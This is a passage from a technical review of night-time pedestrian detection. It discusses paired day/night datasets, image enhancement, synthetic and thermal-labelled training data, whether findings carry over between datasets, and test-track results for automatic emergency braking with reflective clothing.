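A simulation like the one behind KI-A can render the scene again with a different jacket or wall, which avoids the rim left by editing a photograph. It can also recalculate shadows and reflected light, which a photo edit leaves unchanged. The result would still apply primarily to simulated people.

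### The same road by day and by night

Researchers can photograph the same scene by day and at night instead of imitating darkness. In *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this on a closed 69-acre test field at Chang'an University in China. They recorded a drive at about 9 miles per hour, then had an automated vehicle follow the same path once by day and once at night. The vehicle located itself by matching laser scans to a detailed map of the field. Software paired day and night images taken from positions no more than 5 centimetres apart, and four people removed pairs in which something had moved or the alignment was poor, leaving 9,538 pairs.

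The parked cars in each scene stayed in place between the two drives. The researchers varied the streetlights and the cars' headlights to create 12 kinds of night lighting, including glare from high beams, which gamma compression doesn't reproduce. The photographs also contain real sensor noise. But the slow speed makes them easier for a detector than photographs taken in ordinary traffic, because a car travelling at 50 km/h would produce more motion blur in a long exposure.

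Such pairs of day and night images would let researchers count, person by person, which detections are lost and gained under real light. DarkDriving doesn't provide this count for pedestrians, because the field where the images were recorded had little traffic and Wang and colleagues labelled only cars. They also report detection results only for the night images, so the drop from day to night is unknown even for cars.

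The researchers tested low-light enhancement, in which software brightens a dark image before the detector processes it. They used two versions of the detector YOLOv11. One was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the other was trained further on DarkDriving's daytime images. The table gives average precision for cars at night, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Image given to the detector | Trained on COCO | Further trained on daytime images |
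|---|---|---|
| Original night image | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| CLIP-LIT | 0.309 | 0.183 |
| EnlightenGAN | 0.291 | 0.093 |
| LLFormer | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Retinexformer | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| LightTheNight | 0.227 | 0.141 |
| SNR-Aware | 0.363 | 0.550 |

With the COCO detector, five of the six enhancement methods made detection worse. Retinexformer nearly halved the detection score even though it brought the night images much closer to their daytime partners, so an image can resemble daylight and still lack the details a detector needs. Retinexformer's reported image quality corresponds to a typical error of about 17 grey levels per pixel, compared with about 120 for the unenhanced night images.

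The detector's score on the original night images also fell after the further training, from 0.316 to 0.166. The extra images showed the same roads and the same kinds of parked car, but only by day. The similar setting didn't make up for the difference in lighting, and the further training may have erased some of what the detector had learned about darkness from COCO.

The score of 0.550 with SNR-Aware probably overstates how much enhancement would help on an unfamiliar road. Wang and colleagues split each drive at random into training and test images, so the enhancement network had trained on daytime views of nearly the same spots, with the same parked cars, and may have partly learned what belonged in the dark areas. When they adapted SNR-Aware somewhat to nuScenes and used it for three-dimensional detection on that dataset's night scenes, a camera-only detector's average precision rose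 only from 0.134 to 0.148.

### When brightening a dark image helps

Many enhancement methods estimate how much light fell on each part of the scene and divide it out. Eje and colleagues used a small network of this type called SCI, short for Self-Calibrated Illumination. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1:

Enhanced value = min(original value / estimated illumination, 1)

Brightening an image by dividing its pixel values doesn't recover lost information. If a coat has a value of 0.10 with noise of 0.02, dividing by 0.2 gives 0.50 with noise of 0.10, so the noise is still a fifth of the signal. When this brightening improves detection, the dark image must already have contained enough information that the detector wasn't using. Training on dark images might also help.

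Division can also remove information. If the network estimates an illumination of 0.7 around the pale person (0.78) and the pale wall behind them (0.75), both values exceed 1 after the division. Both are then clipped to the same white, and the person's outline disappears. Eje and colleagues saw an extreme case in simulated dust haze, where SCI turned the already bright images completely white.

In their results for potholes and speed bumps, the benefit of SCI varies with the light and the detector. Each cell gives mAP@50 without SCI, then with it.

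| Detector | Dusk | Night | Severe darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 0.861 → 0.722 | 0.612 → 0.679 | 0.324 → 0.387 |
| YOLOv12n | 0.867 → 0.706 | 0.570 → 0.601 | 0.305 → 0.368 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.855 → 0.713 | 0.590 → 0.582 | 0.268 → 0.282 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.755 → 0.523 | 0.548 → 0.442 | 0.215 → 0.208 |

At dusk, SCI lowered every detector's score by 16% to 31%, a much larger drop than dusk alone had caused. At night, it raised the scores of two detectors and lowered those of the other two. Faster R-CNN did worse with SCI at every level.

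Eje and colleagues therefore added a rule that measures each image's mean brightness. It leaves images above 0.40 unchanged, moderately enhances those between 0.20 and 0.40, and removes noise from darker ones before strongly enhancing them. At dusk, the rule recovered 71% to 90% of the loss that SCI had caused, but no detector did better than it had without enhancement. In severe darkness, all four detectors scored lower with the rule than with plain SCI, perhaps because of the noise removal.

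The rule also uses an average over the whole image, so a few bright lamps can result in too little enhancement for a pedestrian in the dark.

### Adding artificial night images to the training data

Labelling night images for training is expensive, so some researchers convert labelled daytime images to night and reuse the annotations.

George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, built a converter called Contrastive-SDXL. It adapts a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. They trained it to reduce a sum of four penalties:

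Total = content + 0.5 × pedestrians + 0.1 × identity + 0.01 × realism

The content penalty grows when a patch of the generated night image no longer corresponds to the same patch of the daytime image. The pedestrian penalty grows when a separate detector, YOLO11, no longer finds people at their annotated positions. The identity penalty discourages changes to images that already show night. The realism penalty is high when another network can distinguish the generated image from a real night photograph.

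The researchers converted 4,266 daytime images from EuroCity Persons and used them to further train two detectors that had already been trained on images of daytime streets. One was a Cascade Mask R-CNN from the pedestrian-detection toolkit Pedestron, and the other was YOLO26x, a recent general detector. The table gives log-average miss rates on real images. "Reasonable" is the subset of larger, less hidden people, and "All" is the broadest subset.

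| Training after the daytime images | Tested | Pedestron, Reasonable | Pedestron, All | YOLO26x, Reasonable | YOLO26x, All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day | 4% | 14% | 4% | 15% |
| None | Night | 11% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| Artificial night images | Night | 9% | 16% | 9% | 18% |
| Artificial plus about 213 real night images | Night | 8% | 15% | 9% | 17% |
| Artificial plus about 853 real night images | Night | 8% | 14% | – | – |
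| 4,000 real night images | Night | 7% | 14% | 7% | 16% |

The last row gives the best estimate of the role of scarcity. A simple measure is the share of the gap between day and night that the training closes:

Share closed = (night miss rate before − night miss rate after) / (night miss rate before − day miss rate)

Training on real night images closes the whole gap between day and night for Pedestron on the broadest subset, and three quarters of it for YOLO26x. On the reasonable subset, which contains people who should be fairly easy to see, it closes 57% of the gap for Pedestron and 50% for YOLO26x. A shortage of night images therefore explains much of the loss, but the miss rate for the reasonable subset is still 7% at night, compared with 4% by day. The remaining difference could come from noise, weak outlines, a night training set that was still too small, or differences between the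 people in the two test sets.

The artificial images recovered less. Pedestron's improvement from 20% to 16% is substantial, but YOLO26x's one-point change could be chance, since most results are given in whole percentages. With about 853 real images added, Pedestron matched the result of training on 4,000. George and colleagues don't report a detector trained on those 853 images alone, so the artificial images may have contributed less than the comparison suggests.

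The converted images came from the validation part of the dataset, so they added new streets and people to the training data as well as darkness. Some of the gain may have come from these new scenes. Training on the same 4,266 images without the conversion would have separated the two effects.

George and colleagues also ran two other converters on the same daytime images, and neither helped by itself. Pedestron's miss rate was 21% after training on CycleGAN-Turbo's output and 37% after training on InstructPix2Pix's. Adding new streets was therefore not enough to improve detection, though both converters also distorted or obscured some of the people. InstructPix2Pix also shrank the images from 1,920 by 1,024 pixels to 576 by 320, which reduces a person 50 pixels tall to about 16. George and colleagues used both converters with their default settings but had trained their own on night images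 from EuroCity Persons.

Artificial night images probably contain too few of the people who are hardest to see, because the pedestrian penalty trains the converter to keep everyone detectable by YOLO11. A real person in a black coat between two streetlights may be almost invisible, and a daytime photograph doesn't show where the light would fall at night. The improvement shows that detectors benefit from training on night scenes in general, but it doesn't show that they learn to find people with weak outlines.

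### Labelling dark images with thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record body heat, so they can be used to label real night images without relying on visible light. Bouzoulas, Alamikkotervo and Ojala (2025), in *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection*, used KAIST, a dataset of aligned colour and thermal street images. They trained detectors on daytime thermal images, applied them to thermal images from dark streets, and copied the resulting boxes onto the matching colour images. They then trained colour-image detectors on these boxes and, for comparison, others on boxes drawn by human annotators.

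In most cases, detectors trained on the automatic labels did as well as or better than those trained on the human ones. With a confidence threshold of 0.25 for the labels, mAP@50 rose from 0.261 to 0.321 for YOLOv11, from 0.292 to 0.307 for Faster R-CNN, and from 0.397 to 0.442 for RF-DETR, a transformer-based network. This is surprising because the thermal YOLO detector that produced the labels had found only 54% of the annotated people.

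Bouzoulas and colleagues suggest that the human annotations include people who are barely visible or mostly hidden, and that these examples interfere with training. A thermal detector can find a warm person in a black coat, so the omitted people may have been hidden or distant more often than merely dark. Both sets of labels covered the same dark streets, so the comparison is about label quality and doesn't test whether adding dark images helps.

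In a follow-up study, *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection*, Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues (2026) mounted a thermal and a colour camera side by side on a car and recorded 60 hours of driving in Espoo and Helsinki. They kept a thermal detection as a label if its confidence was at least 0.25 and its height at least 2% of the image. They discarded frames with doubtful or very small detections, so that a detector wouldn't learn to treat an unlabelled person as background.

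The test set contained about 1,400 hand-labelled dark images from an area that didn't appear in the training data. YOLOv11 trained only on COCO had an mAP@50 of 0.199 and a log-average miss rate of 81.5%. Further training on 51,483 automatically labelled images improved these to 0.282 and 75.0%. Further training on 441 hand-labelled images instead made the results slightly worse than with COCO training alone, at 0.188 and 83.2%.

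Adding a large number of dark images therefore helped, while adding a few hundred did not. The extra images also came from the same camera, region and season as the test images, and any of these could have contributed. A fair test of the effect of darkness would compare the extra images with the same number of daytime images from the same car.

The benefit was less clear for RF-DETR. Its mAP@50 rose from 0.204 to 0.219, but its best F1 score fell from 0.228 to 0.151. Automatic labels can also be slightly misplaced, because the images from two side-by-side cameras line up exactly at only one distance, here 20 metres.

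After training on tens of thousands of dark images, the detectors still missed most of the people in these test sets. Even the improved YOLOv11 had a recall of 0.208 at its best F1 score, and the best recall on KAIST was 0.369. Many of the people in the Finnish images were far from the car, so their small size in the image may explain as many of the misses as the darkness does.

### Teaching a network to separate people from the background

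If faint outlines cause misses, a network that separates people from their surroundings more sharply should do better with the same training images. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Nighttime Pedestrian Detection Based on Fore-Background Contrast Learning*. "Contrast" in the title means a difference between features inside the network, not between grey values.

A network's middle layers produce many feature maps, each of which responds to a different pattern. The added module estimates, for every position, a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to a person, and takes one minus that value as background. It uses the two to calculate how important each feature map is for people (f) and for the background (b), and then rescales the map:

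New feature map = old feature map × (f − b)

A map that responds equally to people and walls gets a weight near zero, while one that responds mainly to people keeps most of its strength.

On NightOwls, a dataset of night and dawn street images, the log-average miss rate for the reasonable subset fell from 16.28% to 13.64%. Part of the gain came from redesigning the layers that combine features at different scales, which lowered the rate to 15.66% on its own. With the module but without its background term, which compares people with the background, the rate was 14.98%, so that term accounts for 1.34 points.

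Those figures don't show that the module overcomes low contrast in the image. Adding it to the redesigned network helped most with partly hidden people, whose miss rate fell from 53.06% to 46.91%, while the miss rate for small people stayed almost the same. The benefit also depended on the size of the module's filters, and two of the four combinations that Yao and colleagues tried were no better than the redesign alone.

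They also trained and tested the network on LLVIP, which pairs visible and thermal images of dark streets. The module lowered the miss rate from 20.90% to 19.78% on the visible images and from 9.02% to 7.98% on the thermal ones. Both drops are about one percentage point, so the module probably improves detection in general rather than compensating specifically for poor visible light.

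## Whether the effects carry over between datasets

A result from one dataset may not hold on another. The enhancement method SNR-Aware, for example, helped far more on DarkDriving than on nuScenes. The Volkswagen findings on weak outlines, smooth backgrounds and bright pedestrians might also apply only to certain images.

To say that such an effect carries over can mean three things:

- The factor is shared: recall falls under the same condition, such as a very weak outline, on both datasets.
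- The loss is equal: recall falls by the same amount on both.
- The sensitivity stays with the detector: a detector that misses bright people on the dataset it trained on also misses them on a dataset it has never seen.

An engineer deciding which conditions to test only needs to know that the same factor affects detection in both datasets. Someone who uses simulated images to estimate how many people a vehicle would miss needs that factor to reduce detection by the same amount in simulated and real images. A carmaker that installs a finished detector in a new vehicle needs to know whether the detector will still be sensitive to the same conditions there.

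### What the 2022 study can support

The Volkswagen study gives some evidence that the same factors affect detection on different datasets. Smajić judged 14 of his 21 factors on both KI-A and CityPersons, and reached the same verdict on both datasets for 11 of them. He judged that eight of these limit performance on both datasets, including weak outlines and smooth backgrounds, and that three limit it on neither. He reached different verdicts for foreground brightness, crowdedness and the number of visible pixels. Each graph shows the curves for both datasets, so he judged each curve with the other in view.

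The study can't show that the losses are equal. Smajić rates the severity of distance as "Medium" on both datasets, but the curves have different shapes. The KI-A detectors did worse with people very close to the camera, while the CityPersons detectors did best with them.

The factor values may not be comparable either, because CityPersons has a higher image resolution than KI-A. Suppose a picture of a brick wall doubles in width and height while its edges stay equally sharp. The edges become twice as long in pixels, but the wall covers four times as many pixels, so its mean edge strength halves. A wall with a background edge strength of 0.1 could therefore be busier in CityPersons than in KI-A.

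The bounding boxes also differ. *EuroCity Persons* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2019) explains that CityPersons annotators drew a vertical line for each person, and software turned it into a box with a fixed ratio of width to height. Boxes in KI-A vary in shape. Smajić measures the background inside the box, so the measure covers a different area around the body in each dataset.

The study doesn't test whether a detector's sensitivity carries over to other datasets, because it reports each detector's results only on the dataset last used to train that detector. The table gives invented percentage-point losses in recall for bright people under two explanations.

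| Trained on | Tested on | Loss if it depends on the detector | Loss if it depends on the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KI-A | KI-A | 30 | 30 |
| KI-A | CityPersons | 30 | 0 |
| CityPersons | KI-A | 0 | 30 |
| CityPersons | CityPersons | 0 | 0 |

The study covers only the top and bottom rows, where both explanations predict the same result. The researchers could fill in the other two rows without further training by running each trained network on the other dataset's test images.

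### Why bright pedestrians could differ between the datasets

If bright pedestrians really are harder to detect on KI-A than on CityPersons, the rendering might be the cause. A simulation uses a model of the fabric to calculate the light on a coat, so a white coat in strong sun may come out as a flat patch where a photograph would still show folds and seams.

The camera's processing also affects which people count as bright. Braun and colleagues recorded EuroCity Persons with a 16-bit camera and then reduced the images to 8 bits with a logarithmic curve, using different settings for day and night. They describe the cameras behind CityPersons as similar. They don't give the settings, but a curve of this kind could be:

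New value = 255 × ln(1 + 100 × light) / ln(101)

Light is given here on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the camera's maximum. For a coat at 0.8 in front of a wall at 0.2, the curve raises the coat's grey value from 204 to 243 and the wall's from 51 to 168. The coat's brightness rises from 0.80 to 0.95, but the difference in grey value at its outline falls from 153 to 75. With the curve, a person reaches a brightness of 0.9 at 63% of the maximum light instead of 90%. If KI-A and CityPersons used different curves, people with a brightness of 0.9 in the two datasets would be in quite different light, and the contrast at their outlines would differ too.

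CityPersons also contains only daytime images in dry weather, so its brightest pedestrians are probably people in pale clothes or direct sun. Neither CityPersons nor KI-A, whose darkest time of day has a low sun, includes people lit by headlights. In EuroCity Persons, Braun and colleagues found that recall dropped for pedestrians closer than 8 metres. They suggest that the recording vehicle's headlights may have caused this by creating very bright spots on the lower body. They did not test this explanation, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the flat CityPersons curve as evidence about bright pedestrians in general.

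### How many pedestrians a flat curve needs

CityPersons may also have too few bright people to show a drop. For a recall R measured on n pedestrians, the 95% margin is roughly:

Margin = 1.96 × √[R × (1 − R) / n]

At a recall of 0.8, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points for 40 pedestrians and 1.2 points for 4,000. A curve could therefore look flat across an interval containing 40 pedestrians even if recall fell by 10 points, but the drop would be detectable with 4,000 independent cases.

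According to Braun and colleagues, CityPersons has about 35,000 annotated pedestrians and riders in 5,000 images. Smajić's 500 test images should therefore contain about 3,500, before he leaves out those who are distant or heavily crowded. If 1% of them have a brightness of 0.9 or more, there are 35 such people, and if 0.1% do, there are three or four. The formula above doesn't work well for so few people. An exact calculation shows that finding four people out of five is compatible with a true recall anywhere between 0.28 and 0.99. Smajić's histograms can't narrow down how many people in the test images are this bright, because they describe the training images.

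The smoothing can hide the shortage of data. Local regression usually fits each point of the curve to a fixed share of the data, so where data are sparse it uses values from farther away. The height of the curve at a brightness of 0.9 may then depend mostly on people with a brightness of 0.6 or 0.7.

On KI-A, the margin of 1.2 points for 4,000 pedestrians would be too optimistic, because the same simulated figures appear in many images. A standard correction for repeated cases is:

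Effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of images per figure, and ρ measures how similar the results for one figure are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the 4,000 bright pedestrians were 20 figures in 200 images each, and ρ were 0.2, they would provide as much information as 98 independent people, and the margin would be about 8 points.

A visible drop in recall on one dataset and a flat curve on the other are not enough to show that the datasets differ, because the difference between the two results has its own margin of error. Suppose recall for bright people is 30 points below the usual level on KI-A and 10 points below it on CityPersons, where the test set has only ten bright people. The two losses differ by 20 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about ±28 points, so the true losses could be equal.

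### Why agreement between the datasets is weaker than it looks

The CityPersons result on weak outlines and smooth backgrounds agrees with the KI-A result but does not independently replicate it, because the CityPersons detectors started from weights trained on KI-A, as both Bayzidi and colleagues and Smajić state. If a network came to depend on sharp outlines while training on KI-A, that dependence could survive the further training and cause the same drop on CityPersons.

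Braun and colleagues showed that a detector's starting weights can matter when the final dataset is small. They trained Faster R-CNN on CityPersons, once directly and once after training on EuroCity Persons. Training first on EuroCity Persons lowered the log-average miss rate from 17.2% to 14.9% on the reasonable subset, and from 38.9% to 30.0% for people who appear small in the image. Training first on KITTI, a smaller set of driving images, left the rate for the reasonable subset at 17.2%.

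The starting weights made little difference when the final training dataset was the much larger EuroCity Persons. The miss rate was 7.3% without earlier training on another detection dataset and between 7.2% and 7.7% with it. Smajić's detectors resemble the case in which earlier training matters, because they had about twenty times as many training images from KI-A as from CityPersons. However, Braun and colleagues measured average performance, so their results don't show whether sensitivity to a particular factor carries over.

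The occlusion results for KI-A and CityPersons are also linked, because Smajić used a formula fitted to KI-A to estimate how much of each CityPersons pedestrian was hidden.

Because the CityPersons detectors started from the KI-A weights, a disagreement between the datasets is more informative than an agreement. If the KI-A detectors were sensitive to bright people, the CityPersons detectors started out with the same sensitivity. A flat curve based on enough people would then mean that further training had removed the sensitivity, or that bright people look different in real images. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by testing the KI-A weights on CityPersons before any further training. Training the networks on CityPersons without using KI-A would also make the agreements on outlines and backgrounds more independent.

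### The 2015 comparison of Caltech and KITTI

In an older study, *An Exploration of Why and When Pedestrian Detection Fails*, Rajaram, Ohn-Bar and Trivedi (2015) trained separate versions of ACF, a detector built from decision trees, on Caltech and KITTI. They applied nearly the same rules to both test sets, counting people who were at least 25 pixels tall, not heavily hidden and mostly inside the image.

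On Caltech, the version trained there had an average precision of 37.0, while the one trained on KITTI had 17.2. The gap was much smaller on KITTI, where the version trained there scored 57.8 and the one trained on Caltech scored 50.1. Rajaram and colleagues suspect that training on KITTI's higher-resolution images made the detector favour sharp features, so it rejected people in the less detailed Caltech images. They propose smoothing the images but do not test this. If they are right, how much weak edges impair a detector depends partly on how sharp its training images were, and a detector trained on a crisp simulation might be impaired more than one trained on real photographs.

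The misses also had different causes. Most misses on Caltech involved small people, while occlusion was the largest cause on KITTI. The two versions may still have had the same weaknesses, because 53% of the people in Caltech were less than 50 pixels tall, compared with about 21% in KITTI. Suppose a detector misses 60% of small people and 20% of everyone else on both datasets. Small people would then account for 77% of its misses on Caltech but 44% on KITTI. To compare losses between datasets, researchers therefore have to compare recall within each group, not each group's share of the misses.

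The size of a loss also depends on the confidence threshold. The Caltech detector found small people when the threshold allowed more than one false alarm per image, but it gave them low scores.

Rajaram and colleagues noticed that, on both datasets, the false alarms with the highest scores had strong changes in grey value from left to right, like those at the sides of a standing person. This suggests that the detector relied on such edges on both datasets, but the evidence is a small selection of examples. The study did not measure brightness or contrast, and ACF is not a deep network, so the study provides little evidence about how a current detector handles bright pedestrians.

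### Training on one real dataset and testing on another

Braun and colleagues ran a similar test with Faster R-CNN, using only the daytime part of EuroCity Persons. For KITTI, the table gives average precision (higher is better) on people of moderate difficulty. For the other two datasets, it gives log-average miss rates (lower is better) on the reasonable subset. Open Images is a large collection of general photographs.

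| Trained on | KITTI, average precision | CityPersons, miss rate | EuroCity Persons, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 72.3 | 57.7% | 65.6% |
| CityPersons | 65.2 | 17.2% | 31.6% |
| EuroCity Persons | 68.7 | 22.5% | 7.3% |
| Open Images | 65.1 | 49.8% | 52.3% |

On each test set, the detector trained on the same dataset performed best. The gap was particularly large on EuroCity Persons, where the detector trained on CityPersons had a miss rate more than four times that of the one trained on EuroCity Persons, even though both datasets show European streets by day and come from similar cameras. In the other direction, the miss rate rose only from 17.2% to 22.5%. EuroCity Persons, the larger and more varied dataset, produced a detector that coped better with unfamiliar images.

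These are averages over everyone in the test set, so we can't tell from them which people the detectors missed. The added misses could be concentrated among people with weak outlines or spread evenly across everyone. If they were spread evenly, recall would be lower for all groups on the new dataset, but the loss related to outlines would be about the same as before.

Differences in evaluation can also look like differences between datasets. Braun and colleagues define the "reasonable" subset as people over 40 pixels tall who are less than 40% hidden. When they switched to the CityPersons researchers' definition, which counts a different set of people, the miss rate on CityPersons fell from 17.2% to 12.2%.

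### Day, night and region within EuroCity Persons

Using only EuroCity Persons avoids many of these differences. Braun and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on equally large sets of daytime images, night images and a mixture of the two. They tested each version on both day and night images, so their results include all the combinations that the Volkswagen study did not test. The figures are log-average miss rates for the reasonable subset.

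| Trained on | Tested by day | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 14.5% | 33.4% |
| Night | 21.3% | 18.6% |
| Day and night | 14.6% | 23.1% |

The detector trained on daytime images did 18.9 points worse at night than by day, while the one trained on night images did 2.7 points better at night. Sensitivity to darkness therefore depends on the training data as well as the images. The night images still seem to be somewhat harder, because the miss rate was 4.1 points higher at night when each detector worked in the light it had trained on.

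A comparable experiment on brightness would train one detector mostly on pale pedestrians and another mostly on dark ones, then test both on each group.

Night-time losses vary between detectors even on the same dataset. In 2026 experiments by George and colleagues, detectors trained on daytime images from EuroCity Persons also did worse at night, but the miss rate rose by only 7 points for Pedestron and 6 for YOLO26x. Newer networks may explain part of the difference, and the amount of training data probably explains another part. Braun and colleagues had reduced their daytime training set to match the small night set. With the full daytime set, their detector had a daytime miss rate of 9.4% instead of 14.5%.

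Li and colleagues found that ALFNet performed much worse at night on BDD100k. ALFNet had probably been trained on CityPersons, which suggests that a detector can be sensitive to darkness on images from a dataset it was not trained on. CityPersons has no night images, so nobody can check whether the loss would be equally large there.

George and colleagues deliberately stayed within EuroCity Persons. They note that combining its daytime images with night images from NightOwls would mix the change in light with differences in image characteristics and annotation rules. They did apply their day-to-night converter to images from another dataset, TJU-DHD, but only inspected the results by eye, so their work doesn't show whether a detector trained on artificial night images also improves on a different dataset.

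Region has a smaller effect than darkness. Braun and colleagues compared cities in Germany and Switzerland with cities further east, such as Prague, Budapest and Zagreb, while keeping season, weather, time of day and crowding similar. They averaged results over 20 different splits into training and test sets, with 15,000 pedestrians in each training set. Training on images from the other region raised the miss rate from 12.8% to 14.5% in the western cities and from 9.2% to 11.2% in the eastern ones.

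A statistical test gave probabilities of 0.0098 and 0.0020 for differences at least this large if region had no effect. These probabilities may be too low because the 20 splits reuse the same recordings and so are not independent. The miss rate for a given combination had a standard deviation of up to 2.4 points across the splits, which is larger than the effect of region. A comparison based on one split per dataset, like the Volkswagen study, could easily show a difference that is due only to this variation.

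### A replication that would settle the matter

A better test would use at least three real datasets with different cameras, including at least one with night scenes. EuroCity Persons, BDD100k and nuScenes would be a reasonable choice. CityPersons would add less independent evidence because its cameras resemble those of EuroCity Persons.

The researchers would first measure the factors the same way in every dataset. They would scale each person to the same height in pixels before computing edge strength, and define the background as a band around the body, with a width proportional to the person's size, instead of the rest of the box. Where possible, they would undo each camera's brightness curve so that equal values represent equal shares of the camera's range. EuroCity Persons provides boxes but no masks, so they would also have to create masks, using the same method on every dataset and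 checking a sample by hand.

The researchers would choose the intervals, such as steps of 0.1 in foreground brightness, before looking at any results, and report the number of people in each. At a recall of 0.8, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 250 independent people per interval. If 1% of pedestrians are very bright, the test images would need to contain about 25,000 people. Braun and colleagues withhold the annotations of their official test set, and the public validation set contains about 22,000 pedestrians, or roughly 220 very bright ones at that rate. The researchers would therefore need to split the public images several times and test on a different part each time, keeping nearby frames together so that the same person does not appear in both training and test images.

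Each network would train on only one of the three datasets, with the same number of pedestrians, and start from weights that none of the datasets had influenced. Repeating the training with different splits would show how much the curves vary by chance. Annotation quality would also need checking, because when Braun and colleagues shifted half of their training boxes by four pixels, the miss rate rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, a larger change than region caused.

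The researchers would then test every network on every dataset, which gives nine combinations for three datasets. They would choose each confidence threshold to give the same number of false alarms per image, because a score of 0.5 can be strict for one network and lenient for another. Within each combination, they would compare people of similar size and visibility, and calculate:

Loss = recall in the reference interval − recall in the interval under study

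If the loss for bright people exceeded zero by more than the margin of error for all three networks on their own datasets, brightness would be a shared factor. Testing whether the losses were equal would require comparing the differences between them with the margins of error on those differences. The other six combinations of network and dataset would show whether the loss depends on the network or on the images. Smajić found a drop for bright pedestrians in KI-A, and adding it as a fourth dataset would show whether that drop is specific to simulated images.

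## Tests with real vehicles at night and with reflective clothing

On a test track, researchers can change the light or a dummy's clothes and record how a finished car responds. The car's camera films a real scene, so the result doesn't depend on how well someone edited or simulated an image. However, these tests usually record whether the car warned the driver or braked, not what its network detected.

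Most tests with real vehicles concern automatic emergency braking (AEB), which warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react in time.

### Crashes on lit and unlit roads

Crash records suggest that pedestrian AEB works poorly in the dark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, found that vehicles with it had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall than vehicles without it, but no fewer at night on roads without streetlights (*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, 2022). A summary of the same research by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia gives reductions of 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light.

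Speed could explain part of this difference, because the research also found no benefit at 50 mph or more, and unlit roads are often fast rural ones. A car going too fast to stop in time will hit the pedestrian even if the camera works perfectly.

IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that four of 23 vehicles earned the top grade in the institute's first ratings for night-time performance, and that most struggled in some tests with their low beams. Vehicles that received no credit barely slowed in several tests, even with their high beams on.

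### Four outfits under three levels of street lighting

Kidd and Spivey (2025) varied clothing and street lighting in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy crossed from the near side of the road in some runs and from the far side in others.

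It wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- black clothing under a highly reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and major joints
- white clothing

The jacket and strips were retroreflective, which means they send light back towards its source. Headlights therefore make them look very bright to a driver or camera in the same car. Strips on the joints also help drivers recognise the movement of a walking person.

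The researchers set the street lighting at the crosswalk to 0, 10 or 20 lux, measured 1.5 metres above the ground. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux. They used low beams throughout, except in an additional test of black clothing with high beams and no street lighting. For each run, they calculated:

Speed reduction = (speed when braking began − speed at impact) / speed when braking began

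The table gives the Honda and Mazda averages from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Anything below 100% means that the car hit the dummy.

| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, 0 lux | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | – |
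| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | – |
| CX-5, 0 lux | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | – |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | – |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs and the CX-5 in 88% of 59. The Forester hit it only once in 53 runs, when the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux.

The published averages suggest that the Forester slowed much less in that run than the "more than 80%" IIHS states. Its average speed reduction over all its runs was 98%, but if 52 runs were full stops and the other was an 82% reduction, the average would round to 100%. The numbers fit if 82%, the value listed for strips under 10 lux, is the average of five runs, four of them full stops. The remaining run would then be a reduction of only about 10%, so the best of the three cars may have come close to missing the strips once.

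Each value in the table is an average of about four runs, because the researchers stopped testing a condition early when a car responded consistently. One run without braking lowers a four-run average by 25 percentage points. The CR-V's drop from 95% to 62% with a white dummy, as the lighting increased from 10 to 20 lux, could therefore be due to one or two bad runs. The researchers did not run significance tests because there were few vehicles and the differences between them were large.

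The results for the reflective strips are harder to attribute to chance. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda braked in any run, at any level of lighting, when the dummy wore them, although the Mazda always slowed to some extent when the dummy wore only black.

### Street lighting and brightness

More street lighting helped both cars slow down more for a dummy in black. At 20 lux, the CR-V's speed reduction rose from 0% to 39% and the CX-5's from 30% to 84%. This fits the crash records, in which AEB was as effective under artificial light as in daylight. High beams also helped both cars.

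If a brighter person were always easier to detect, white clothing should have worked better still. White cloth might reflect 80% of the light and black cloth 5%. A person in white under 10 lux would then be eight times as bright as a person in black under 20 lux:

(0.80 × 10) / (0.05 × 20) = 8

Adding the same headlights to both cases would make the ratio larger. The CR-V's results fit this prediction, as it slowed by 95% for white under 10 lux and by 39% for black under 20 lux. The CX-5's results contradict it, as that car slowed by 33% for white and 84% for black. Something other than a shortage of light on the pedestrian's body limited the CX-5's response.

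The white dummy is the closest physical counterpart to the very bright pedestrians in KI-A, for whom Smajić found lower recall. The CX-5's results are consistent with this, but the CR-V's show the reverse, and four runs per condition are too few to decide between them.

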